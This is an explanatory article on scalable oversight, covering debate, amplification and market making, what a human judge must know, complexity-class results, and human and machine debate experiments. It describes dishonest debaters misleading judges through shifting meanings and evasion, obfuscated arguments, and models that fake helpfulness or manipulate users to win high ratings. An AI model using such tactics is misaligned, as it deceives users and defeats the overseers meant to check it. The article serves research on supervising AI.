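# What the human judge must already know in debate, amplification and market making

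## The judge's task and what a judge can lack

Debate, amplification and market making are proposals for training AI systems under human supervision when the questions are too hard for the supervisor to answer or check. They come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Researchers at OpenAI published debate and amplification in 2018, and market making followed in 2020. In each procedure, the smallest task is settled by a judge, who is either a person or a model standing in for one. Everything the AI systems learn traces back to the judge's answers, so it matters what she must know, and how much she must think, to give them correctly.

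### Why a person cannot simply grade the answer

Training on human feedback needs someone who can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much they require of that person. She can do some tasks herself, such as labelling images, and the model can copy her. She cannot do others but can recognise a good performance. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it landed. For the most demanding tasks, she cannot judge even a finished answer. If AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, shows her a move, she can judge its quality only if she plays about as well as AlphaZero.

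Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Their examples include economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. A person might eventually judge an economic policy by growth over several years, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy they can measure quickly, such as how satisfied users report being. Once a model optimises the proxy hard enough, faking helpfulness or manipulating users into high ratings may score as well as helping them.

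This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that a system that learns from human approval might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. It can then produce plausible-sounding answers that are wrong in ways nobody notices.

### What remains for the judge to do

All three proposals aim to reduce the question until a person can settle what is left. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short announcement of the debate proposal, describes a dispute that narrows until it reaches a claim "simple enough for direct judging". A leaf judgment is the judge's answer to a task that nobody breaks down further, named after the leaves of a tree whose trunk is the original question.

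In debate, two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. If the debaters have argued well, her decision depends on one disputed claim.

In amplification, the judge receives a hard question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the model answer these, and she combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model is then trained to predict that answer.

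Hubinger proposed market making in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It trains one model to predict what the judge will believe at the end of the procedure, and a second model to produce arguments that move her belief as far as possible from that prediction. Once the predictions stop changing, the judge states what she believes after reading the arguments. A commenter on the proposal observed that she has a harder task than a debate judge, because she has to reach the right conclusion rather than just pick the better of two arguments.

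All of these procedures rely on a decomposition, which is a set of smaller questions or claims whose answers together settle the larger one. The AI systems look for the decomposition in debate, while the judge has to look for it in basic amplification.

### Facts, reasoning and method

A question can be too hard for someone for several different reasons. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes a lack of domain knowledge from limited cognitive capacity. Deciding whether an injury counts as medical malpractice may depend on medicine and law that the judge has never learned, while designing the best transit system may take more computation than any person can manage. A judge could also fail at the malpractice question for reasons other than these two.

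A judge can lack domain facts, which are information about the subject that nobody can work out by thinking longer. For example, a careful judge without access to the case file could think for a week and still not know whether the surgeon ordered a second scan. Domain facts include general medical knowledge as well as the particulars of the case, since a judge cannot deduce the safe dose of a drug by reasoning alone.

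An experienced surgeon who gets the file two minutes before her next operation has every fact she needs, either on the page or in her head. But reaching a verdict takes many inferences, each building on the last, about the dose, the patient's weight, the timing of the symptoms and what a competent colleague would have noticed at each hour, and she has time for only a few of them. Her limit is reasoning depth, the number of steps of inference that a judge can carry out reliably in the time allowed.

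A juror with the complete file and a whole week might still not know where to start because he lacks method knowledge, which is knowing how to break a question into parts or which forms of argument to accept. He doesn't realize that the question splits into whether the surgeon fell short of accepted practice and whether that shortfall caused the injury. He also doesn't know whether statistics about similar patients should count as an argument.

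It is useful to keep these gaps apart because they have different remedies. A document would help the careful reader and an extra hour might help the surgeon, but neither would do much for the juror, who needs instruction or someone to split the question for him. Debate offers him someone to split the question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look, and whom honest debaters could help. Basic amplification gives him no such help. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, expects amplification to handle the hard problems people want AI to solve, provided that a human can always break a task she cannot solve into easier ones. He adds that only the trained people who supply the data need to be able to do this.

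Debaters may not be able to make up for every gap in method, however. Irving and colleagues worry about arguments that rest on methods the judge does not understand, and they use probabilistic reasoning as an analogy. To use such a method, a debater has to convince the judge that it is sound, and Irving and colleagues concede that this may be impossible.

Experiments blur the distinction further, often on purpose. Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than the judge, and in 2018 such systems barely existed outside games. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed to "replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'" by showing the debaters something the judge cannot see. Their trial used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing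 for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and both had to name their digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games.

That is a large gain, but the judge's handicap was missing facts, and the game ensured that the facts it supplied were true. A debater could choose which pixel to reveal but could not change its colour. The trial therefore gives some evidence that opposing debaters choose informative facts to reveal, but very little about whether a judge can follow a long argument. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that debate needs revealed evidence that cannot be faked. For example, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

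### Formal stand-ins for the judge

To prove anything about these procedures, theorists need a judge with exact properties. They usually represent a person of limited reasoning as a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps she takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary algorithm of this kind, which takes in a statement and returns true or false. For an input of length 60, a polynomial-time procedure that takes the cube of the length needs 216,000 steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second finishes in well under a millisecond. An exponential-time procedure that needs 2 to the power of 60 steps would take the same computer more than 36 years.

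The other stand-in is the oracle, a black box that answers a query in one step. Theorists use it to represent human judgment without describing how that judgment works. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the AI system carries out a computation whose individual steps a human can judge, and the amount of supervision is measured by the number of queries to that human. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the typical case as a recursive tree with the human queries at its leaves. The mathematics is the same whether the oracle's answer came from the case file, an hour's thought or a guess. If the human errs systematically, the theory needs a further device to handle those errors, which is the subject of the Institute's post.

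Once the judge is fixed, one can ask how hard a problem the whole procedure could solve. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. A "problem" here is an endless family of questions with the same form, such as whether a given number is prime. P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check a solution it is given. Irving and colleagues compare P to a person who can do a task and NP to a person who can only recognise when it has been done well.

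Three larger classes matter for the proposals. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For example, one can count the primes up to some enormous number by testing every number in turn and keeping only the running total, which takes exponential time but little memory. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE. EXP contains the problems that can be solved in exponential time, which also allows the use of exponential memory. It includes PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many distinct states, so it must either stop within exponential time or repeat a state and loop forever. NEXP contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time, and the solution may itself be exponentially long. Suppose a short rule describes a map with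 2^n countries. Checking that a proposed colouring in three colours never gives neighbours the same colour takes exponential time, and finding such a colouring may take far longer.

Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is strictly larger than P, but not that PSPACE is larger than P, although nearly all of them expect that it is.

### What it means for a proposal to access a class

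In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) uses these classes to compare proposals. He assumes a polynomial-time human and places no limit on the power of the models. He also assumes optimal play, meaning that the trained models do as well as possible on their loss function, the score that training is meant to minimise. A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy such that any model that is optimal given that strategy solves the problem correctly. The strategy can differ between problems, but it must work for every instance of a given problem. Plain debate accesses PSPACE, and a variant in which debaters question separate copies of their opponent accesses NEXP. The basic forms of amplification and market making access EXP. The result for amplification includes Hubinger's correction in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

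Hubinger warns that the human need not be able to verify the model's answers, even with help. The definition requires only that they be right at the optimum. In one of his constructions for amplification, the human receives a snapshot of a long computation, works out the next snapshot by hand, and asks the model how the computation ends from there. If the model matches her answers perfectly, its answer for each snapshot has to agree with its answer for the next, all the way to a final snapshot where she can read off the result herself. The model is therefore right on every snapshot, but on any given question she has carried out only one step of a possibly enormous computation and trusted the model for the rest. If we drop optimal play and count only the problems whose answers a polynomial-time human could verify, debate reaches only NP instead of PSPACE.

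The construction also reverses the earlier use of an oracle, since here the human consults the model. As one commenter on Hubinger's post worked out, the human's strategy runs in polynomial time only if each call to the model counts as a single step, however long the model takes to answer.

Another commenter rejected the premise that people can solve every problem in P. The commenter could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Yet they could solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although puzzles of this type are among the hardest problems in NP. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, so they don't determine which problems a person can solve with a fixed amount of time, memory and patience.

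This seems plainly correct, and the same comment gives the usual reply, which is to treat the classes as an analogy. Irving and colleagues had already presented theirs as "analogies only", and Hubinger agreed in the discussion that his proofs are "something like analogies" that give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory. But the commenter found the original proof for debate more convincing than Hubinger's, because it relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which real debaters would also have to do, while nobody expects a trained model to step through a computation snapshot by snapshot, as in Hubinger's proof.

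Another objection in the same thread is that a problem being in P means only that a fast algorithm for it exists. Printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in P, because a program that already contains the proof can print it quickly, but this did not help the mathematicians who spent three centuries looking for a proof. Similarly, the definition of access requires that some strategy exist for the human, but not that she could find it. It also assumes that she has the full question. The formal judge therefore lacks only reasoning depth. The model does not cover a judge who lacks the case file or does not know where to start on it.

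Theorists still use the polynomial-time judge, but one recent result comes closer to measuring a fixed human limit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge must look at. In its scheme, one debater writes out the result of every elementary step of a computation, and the other points to a single step as wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the disputed result and the two values that went into it. This takes at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, plus three bits. For a trillion steps, that is about 43 bits, which a patient person could read in a minute. But the two values may be raw data from the original question, and a judge without access to that data cannot complete the check.

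## Debate: deciding one disputed claim

Irving and colleagues set up debate as a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge names a winner. The two systems may give the same opening answer. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible. After training, the developers can skip the argument and use just the opening answer.

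"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because her passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop when the judge first feels sure, because she may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports. Alice also can't switch her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because switching counts as admitting defeat. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument.

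The judge needs few facts for this. She must know which of two places she prefers and when she is leaving. She doesn't need to know how long an expedited passport takes, provided that Alice knows and would object to a false figure. Irving and colleagues noticed something similar in informal games between people. Two players looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see, and each could reveal only one pixel. Alice could still describe as many pixels as she liked, because Bob could expose a lie by revealing the pixel she had lied about. If he didn't, the judge could treat the description as agreed. Players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie, although Irving and colleagues ran no formal experiment.

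A judge can therefore rely on facts she cannot check, as long as both debaters know them and one debater has a reason to object. This is a version of the claim behind Irving and colleagues' whole proposal, that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Irving and colleagues take the idea further with a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Suppose the debaters have narrowed their dispute to whether the free functor is unique. They agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. But Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they don't know whether people are good at checking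 logic full of unfamiliar words. A debater might include a statement that only looks logical. False beliefs could also cause more trouble than ignorance. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge rejects, a single line of argument may not change her mind.

The judge also needs some method knowledge, namely that a debater wins by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the others still sound convincing. Without this rule, the debaters would have to argue every point to the end, and the debate would no longer be short. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find the rule unnatural and need explicit instruction, since a judge may be tempted to reward an emotionally powerful point that nobody has answered.

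### Why two debaters reach PSPACE

In the formal version, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that returns true or false. If H answers a question q without help, it can solve the problems in P. If a model first supplies a hint x, H can check any claim of the form "there exists an x for which H(q, x) is true", which covers the problems in NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the claim becomes "there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) is true". The first model, Alice, chooses x to make H return true, and her opponent, Bob, chooses y to make it return false.

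For example, suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and Alice claims that there is an x that equals every y. She picks a value for x, Bob picks the opposite value for y, and the judge sees that they differ. Alice had no way to win, because the claim is false. Now suppose she claims that for every y there is an equal x. Bob picks y first, Alice picks the same value for x, and she wins, as she should, because this claim is true.

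Longer formulas work the same way. One debater chooses the "there exists" variables, the other chooses the "for all" variables, and the judge evaluates the formula once on the values they chose. With 60 variables there are more than a billion billion combinations, and the judge checks only one. If the number of alternating variables can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, formulas of this kind express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Debate with optimal play therefore solves all of them.

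Such a formula can describe an enormous computation through repeated halving, which Irving and colleagues illustrate by counting primes. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2^40 (about a trillion). Alice gives a total and says how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and the process repeats. After 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only has to check that Alice's subtotals add up.

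A debate about a long simulation works similarly. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob picks the half that he thinks contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The judge has to know the rule for that step, but she doesn't have to follow the rest of the simulation.

The judge also doesn't have to understand the whole debate at once. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time, and the PSPACE result still holds. An amateur can judge a game of Go in much the same way, by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. However, Irving and colleagues suspect that real people would make more mistakes under this restriction.

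All of this depends on optimal play. Without it, only the guarantee for NP remains, because a judge who can check a proof of the answer doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it. The record of a debate is not such a proof. If Bob had matched Alice's bit by mistake when she made the false claim about x and y, the formula would have come out true, and the judge would have accepted a false claim despite doing her own part perfectly. In a formula with 60 variables, she couldn't tell from the record that Bob had made a mistake.

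### What the digit classifier already knew

The experiment with handwritten digits came close to optimal play by keeping the game very small. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge on randomly chosen bright pixels, four or six from each digit, and then left it unchanged. A search program played the debaters. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge's scores, so it could test in advance which pixels would lead the judge to the wrong digit.

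In the main version, both debaters committed to a digit in advance, so the judge only had to decide which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. Irving and colleagues ran the debate on each image once for each of the nine false digits, and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and the liar won if the judge preferred any wrong digit.

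| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, both committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from making the liar commit to a digit. With four pixels, an uncommitted liar and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the result with random pixels. The comparison slightly favours the committed version because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, although letting the liar pick from nine possible lies has the opposite effect.

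The judge saw only a few of the image's pixels, but it had already learned from training what digits look like. For the six-pixel game, it was trained on 30,000 batches of 128 labelled images, or 3.84 million examples counting repeats. A revealed pixel helped it only because it could relate that pixel to the shape of a 7 or a 4. If it had never seen a 7, the debaters couldn't have taught it the shape, because they could reveal only parts of one image and couldn't show it labelled examples. The evidence that debaters choose informative facts therefore applies only to a judge who already has the general knowledge to interpret them.

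The lies that fooled even this well-prepared judge clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

### One query to human judgment

The PSPACE result sets no limit on how hard the honest debater has to work. In principle, it might have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore looks for games that an honest debater can win with little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An oracle again represents human judgment.

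In the basic game, one debater, A, writes out the entire computation. The other, B, points to one step that A supposedly got wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it with at most one query to human judgment, however long the computation is. If A made no mistakes, every step that B could point to will pass. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the results it uses, and B can find it by running the same computation.

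The debaters consult the oracle too, but they do this by predicting what people would say, whereas the judge asks actual people (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras 2024, conference version). The oracle can also stand for search results or sensor readings, so the theory treats a fact that someone can look up in one step as available to the judge.

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She gives the model a plan for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The plan is to search the literature, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, and run the statistics. A carries out the plan and quotes from each study to justify including it or leaving it out.

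Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment, so A has to predict what people would say. Suppose A leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B disputes the estimate, human raters decide whether the study has the flaw A claims. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

The raters need the relevant text of this study, and they need to be able to recognise a methodological flaw. For example, they should know why it matters if half the students dropped out before the exam. They don't need to see any of the other studies or follow the statistics. Raters without this knowledge will still give an answer, and the protocol treats the raters' verdict as correct. If most of them wrongly see a flaw, a debater who predicted their mistake wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it as an open problem how debate should handle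 an oracle that answers some queries wrongly.

Because people disagree with one another, A states a probability, which takes more work to check. Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that a dishonest debater could exploit chance by choosing outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely result. In the newer protocol, both debaters contribute a random number to every draw, so neither can control it. The final answer must also be stable, meaning that a small change in how people answer changes it by at most K times as much.

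If K is 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, and A's estimate must be within 1/600 of the observed share. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so these figures don't predict what would be needed in practice. Still, a "constant" number of queries can be very large, because "constant" means only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

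In the caffeine example, the researcher supplied the method by writing the plan herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which she only asks whether caffeine helps, and A has to propose a plan and justify it step by step. B can dispute any step of the justification. The judge then doesn't need to know how to conduct a meta-analysis, only to recognise whether one piece of the argument for a particular method is clearly sound.

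The guarantee covers only computations that a person could have checked by reading every step. AI systems might reason in ways that don't break down into such steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so a human-readable version of the AI's reasoning should be at most polynomially longer. But if the number of steps is squared, a billion steps become a billion billion, more than any debater could write out. Attempts to skip steps run into obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can locate.

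### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Their upper limit on how many bits the judge must read is log2(number of gates) + 3.

Suppose the question is whether hospital staff ticked all 1,025 boxes in a patient's file. A circuit can answer this with 1,024 AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice argues that at least one box is empty and writes down an output for every gate. Bob argues that staff ticked them all. If he is right, Alice must have given a false output for at least one gate, and he names one such gate. Naming it takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The judge reads those 10 bits, Alice's output for the gate and the gate's two inputs, which makes 13 bits in total. She finds an output of 0 where both inputs are 1,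 so she rules against Alice. Doubling the number of gates would add one bit.

No other scheme could do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^k different bits across all possible debates. If every bit of an n-bit input can affect the answer, she must be able to reach all n, so she must read at least about log2(n) bits. For the 1,025 boxes, she must read at least 11. Letting her choose bits at random and give a wrong verdict up to a third of the time would lower the bound by at most three bits.

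This lower bound also shows that the judge needs access to the entire file, because she looks at no more than two boxes in any one debate about it but can't know in advance which ones. She also has to know which gate Bob has named, what feeds into it and what rule it follows. The paper's later text makes clear that both debaters see the whole input and that the judge looks up individual bits, although one sentence in its definitions implies that the debaters don't know the input.

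The debaters can even do most of the work of deciding who won. If reaching a verdict in an ordinary debate takes a long calculation, Alice writes out the calculation too, and Bob points to the step he disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only on the order of log2(n) bits.

The paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is more than its proof shows, because 20 is roughly the lower bound. The upper bound is 63 if the number of gates in the judge's calculation is the cube of the input's length. A person can still easily read 63 bits, so the practical point holds.

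### Why the result should hold for any oracle

Long before debate was proposed, complexity theorists proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This result, known as IP = PSPACE, does not hold in general when part of the computation consists of asking a person, so it does not make the second debater unnecessary.

The single-prover method turns logic into arithmetic. "x AND y" becomes x times y, and "x OR y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1. The judge then tests the prover's claims at randomly chosen numbers, such as x = 3 and y = 5, because a false claim about the whole formula will almost certainly fail at a random point. She can do this because she knows the formula. But part of the formula might stand for a rater who reads a study and says whether it has a clear flaw.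 The rater can answer questions about a real study, which a computer stores as 0s and 1s, but nobody can say what the rater would answer if the first bit were 3.

A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. In *The need to relativise in debate* (2025), Irving proposes as a rule of thumb that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because we can ask people questions but can't write out their judgment as a formula. He allows for exceptions where something more precise than a person can do the checking.

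Debate passes this test because the debaters only put 0s and 1s into the formula, and the judge evaluates it once. If evaluating it requires asking a person, the judge can do so without changing the rest of the proof. Irving considers passing the test necessary but not sufficient, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not of the debaters' intuition.

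Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept this contrast but think that debate's need for two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. They therefore look for cases in which one prover is enough. One prover isn't enough when the final answer depends on every reply from the oracle being right, because the judge then has to check them all. But some computations are robust, meaning that the output stays the same even if a small fraction of the replies change. If 1% of the replies could change without affecting the output, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust.

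A long legal contract is a hard case for random checks. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used this example in 2023, pointing out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. If one clause in a contract of 10,000 is bad, checking 100 clauses at random would find it only 1% of the time. An opposing debater who spots the bad clause can name it, and the judge then has to read only that clause.

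## Physics debates with lay judges

An opposing debater can expose a bad clause in a contract only if they can find it and the judge can see what is wrong with it. Both conditions were hard to meet in 2019 and 2020, when a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the 2019 debates in *Writeup*. People with a good grasp of physics stood in for future AI systems. The team wanted rules under which debaters would do better by giving honest answers than by giving wrong ones that sound right to a layperson. Rules that failed with these debaters were unlikely to work with an AI system that knew more than any physicist.

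The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same amount, and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended an answer that was clearly worse. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes.

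The judge in these puzzles has all the facts of the case, but she lacks some general physics and has little practice in reasoning with it. Experiments on debate often study judges who instead lack decisive evidence, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. The OpenAI team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but it chose physics because the judge then has to deal with concepts she finds unfamiliar and confusing. It avoided questions that only an observation can settle. A puzzle about slinkies (coiled toy springs) caused problems because videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

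### What the team counted

The team first planned a conventional experiment in which debaters would write statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen no argument and judges who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. It dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates still didn't work reliably with very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question.

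The team then decided to look for an effect too large to need statistics. They wanted judges to be right almost always, and everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a disadvantage. Barnes and colleagues describe how debates failed but not how often, so the 90% is a goal rather than a result. Most of their findings are impressions from debates they ran among themselves. Barnes told Filan in a 2021 interview that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing, and that it was more like "fiddling around".

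The team became stricter about its judges. In *Debate update*, published at the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test. To pass, a candidate had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected the kind of data that the OpenAI team stopped collecting, although on different topics and with looser rules. It includes 507 judgments from people on scientific and technological developments that most of the public has never heard of. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for one statement and the judge could question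 it, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate clearly helped these judges, but their accuracy of 57.6% was still closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to 90%. The low starting point is partly due to the study's design, in which about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of these judges lacked plain information, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew, so the study is weaker evidence about judges who struggle with a concept. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

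### How a short claim can mislead

In the OpenAI team's early debates, where debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest side often avoided committing to anything. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest side replied by asking what "varying" meant and added another question. Judges struggled to track which objections were still unanswered. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in the wrong way and then say only true things that led to the wrong answer.

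The team responded by making debaters choose one disputed claim to argue about in the next round. The debaters repeated this until they reached a narrow claim, and whoever won that last round won the debate. Each argument consisted of two to four claims and had to fit, together with the statement it supported, into 250 characters (about 40 words), which is too short to define an unfamiliar concept precisely.

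One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the air below the waterline was displacing water too, so the total doesn't change and nothing spills. The dishonest debater could claim to mean the ice alone when the honest debater questioned whether displacement increased, and the ice and the air when asked whether the water would spill.

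A physicist would notice the switch in meaning. A judge who isn't sure what displacement is can read each claim carefully and find nothing wrong, because each is true on one reading. Shorter claims make the switch harder to notice because they leave out the context that would fix the meaning. The honest debater has to explain the switch in a few dozen words that the judge can follow, and Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge can't just rule against anyone who is ambiguous either, because honest debaters can't avoid ambiguity in so little space.

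### Cross-examination and payment

The team's main remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of his opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim the debaters later disputed, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it says no, he attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the spill. If it says yes, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If two copies give different answers, he quotes both.

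The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge spends no time on it until someone quotes from it. She then has to recognise that the quoted answer contradicts a claim. This is easier than working out what displacement means, but it still requires her to understand both the answer and the claim.

Cross-examination also takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP in theory. In plain debate, a claim may depend on something too large to write down, such as a valid colouring of the earlier map with 2^n countries. When a debater claims that such a colouring exists, cross-examination lets his opponent ask one copy of him for the colour of a country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows the other's question, so they can only avoid contradictions by answering from a colouring fixed in advance. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed colouring must give the same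 colour to some pair of neighbours. The judge only has to check that the two countries are neighbours and that the copies gave them the same colour. This works provided that the opponent can find such a pair among exponentially many.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so when an answer surprised the opponent, the team's players went back to where the ambiguous term first appeared and replayed the debate from there. This required some good faith on both sides.

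The judge must also know something about the method. Barnes and colleagues tell her to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. So a debater she catches lying loses, and she can accept anything both debaters agree on. She then doesn't have to weigh two whole arguments against each other. The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as judging this way makes honesty the best strategy.

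Under another instruction, when a debater concedes an objection, the judge should assume that she would probably have found it valid after a full debate. The team was fairly sure that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, and the honest debater may concede it just to protect his lead. The right conclusion to draw from a concession depends on the debaters' strategy, which in turn depends on what the judge concludes.

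Recursion also let a dishonest debater raise the same question again and again, so that the debate never reached a claim simple enough to judge. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. The debate ends if neither is willing to do so, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose. This rule requires nothing extra from the judge, but the result has to be a score instead of a simple win.

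The team also needed scores to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while his opponent says 99.99%. If the prize goes to whoever came closer to the truth, the opponent wins 98% of the time. The team therefore adopted a scoring rule that heavily penalises a debater for being nearly certain of something false.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

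None of these rules helps if the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was sure that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

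Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater names some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

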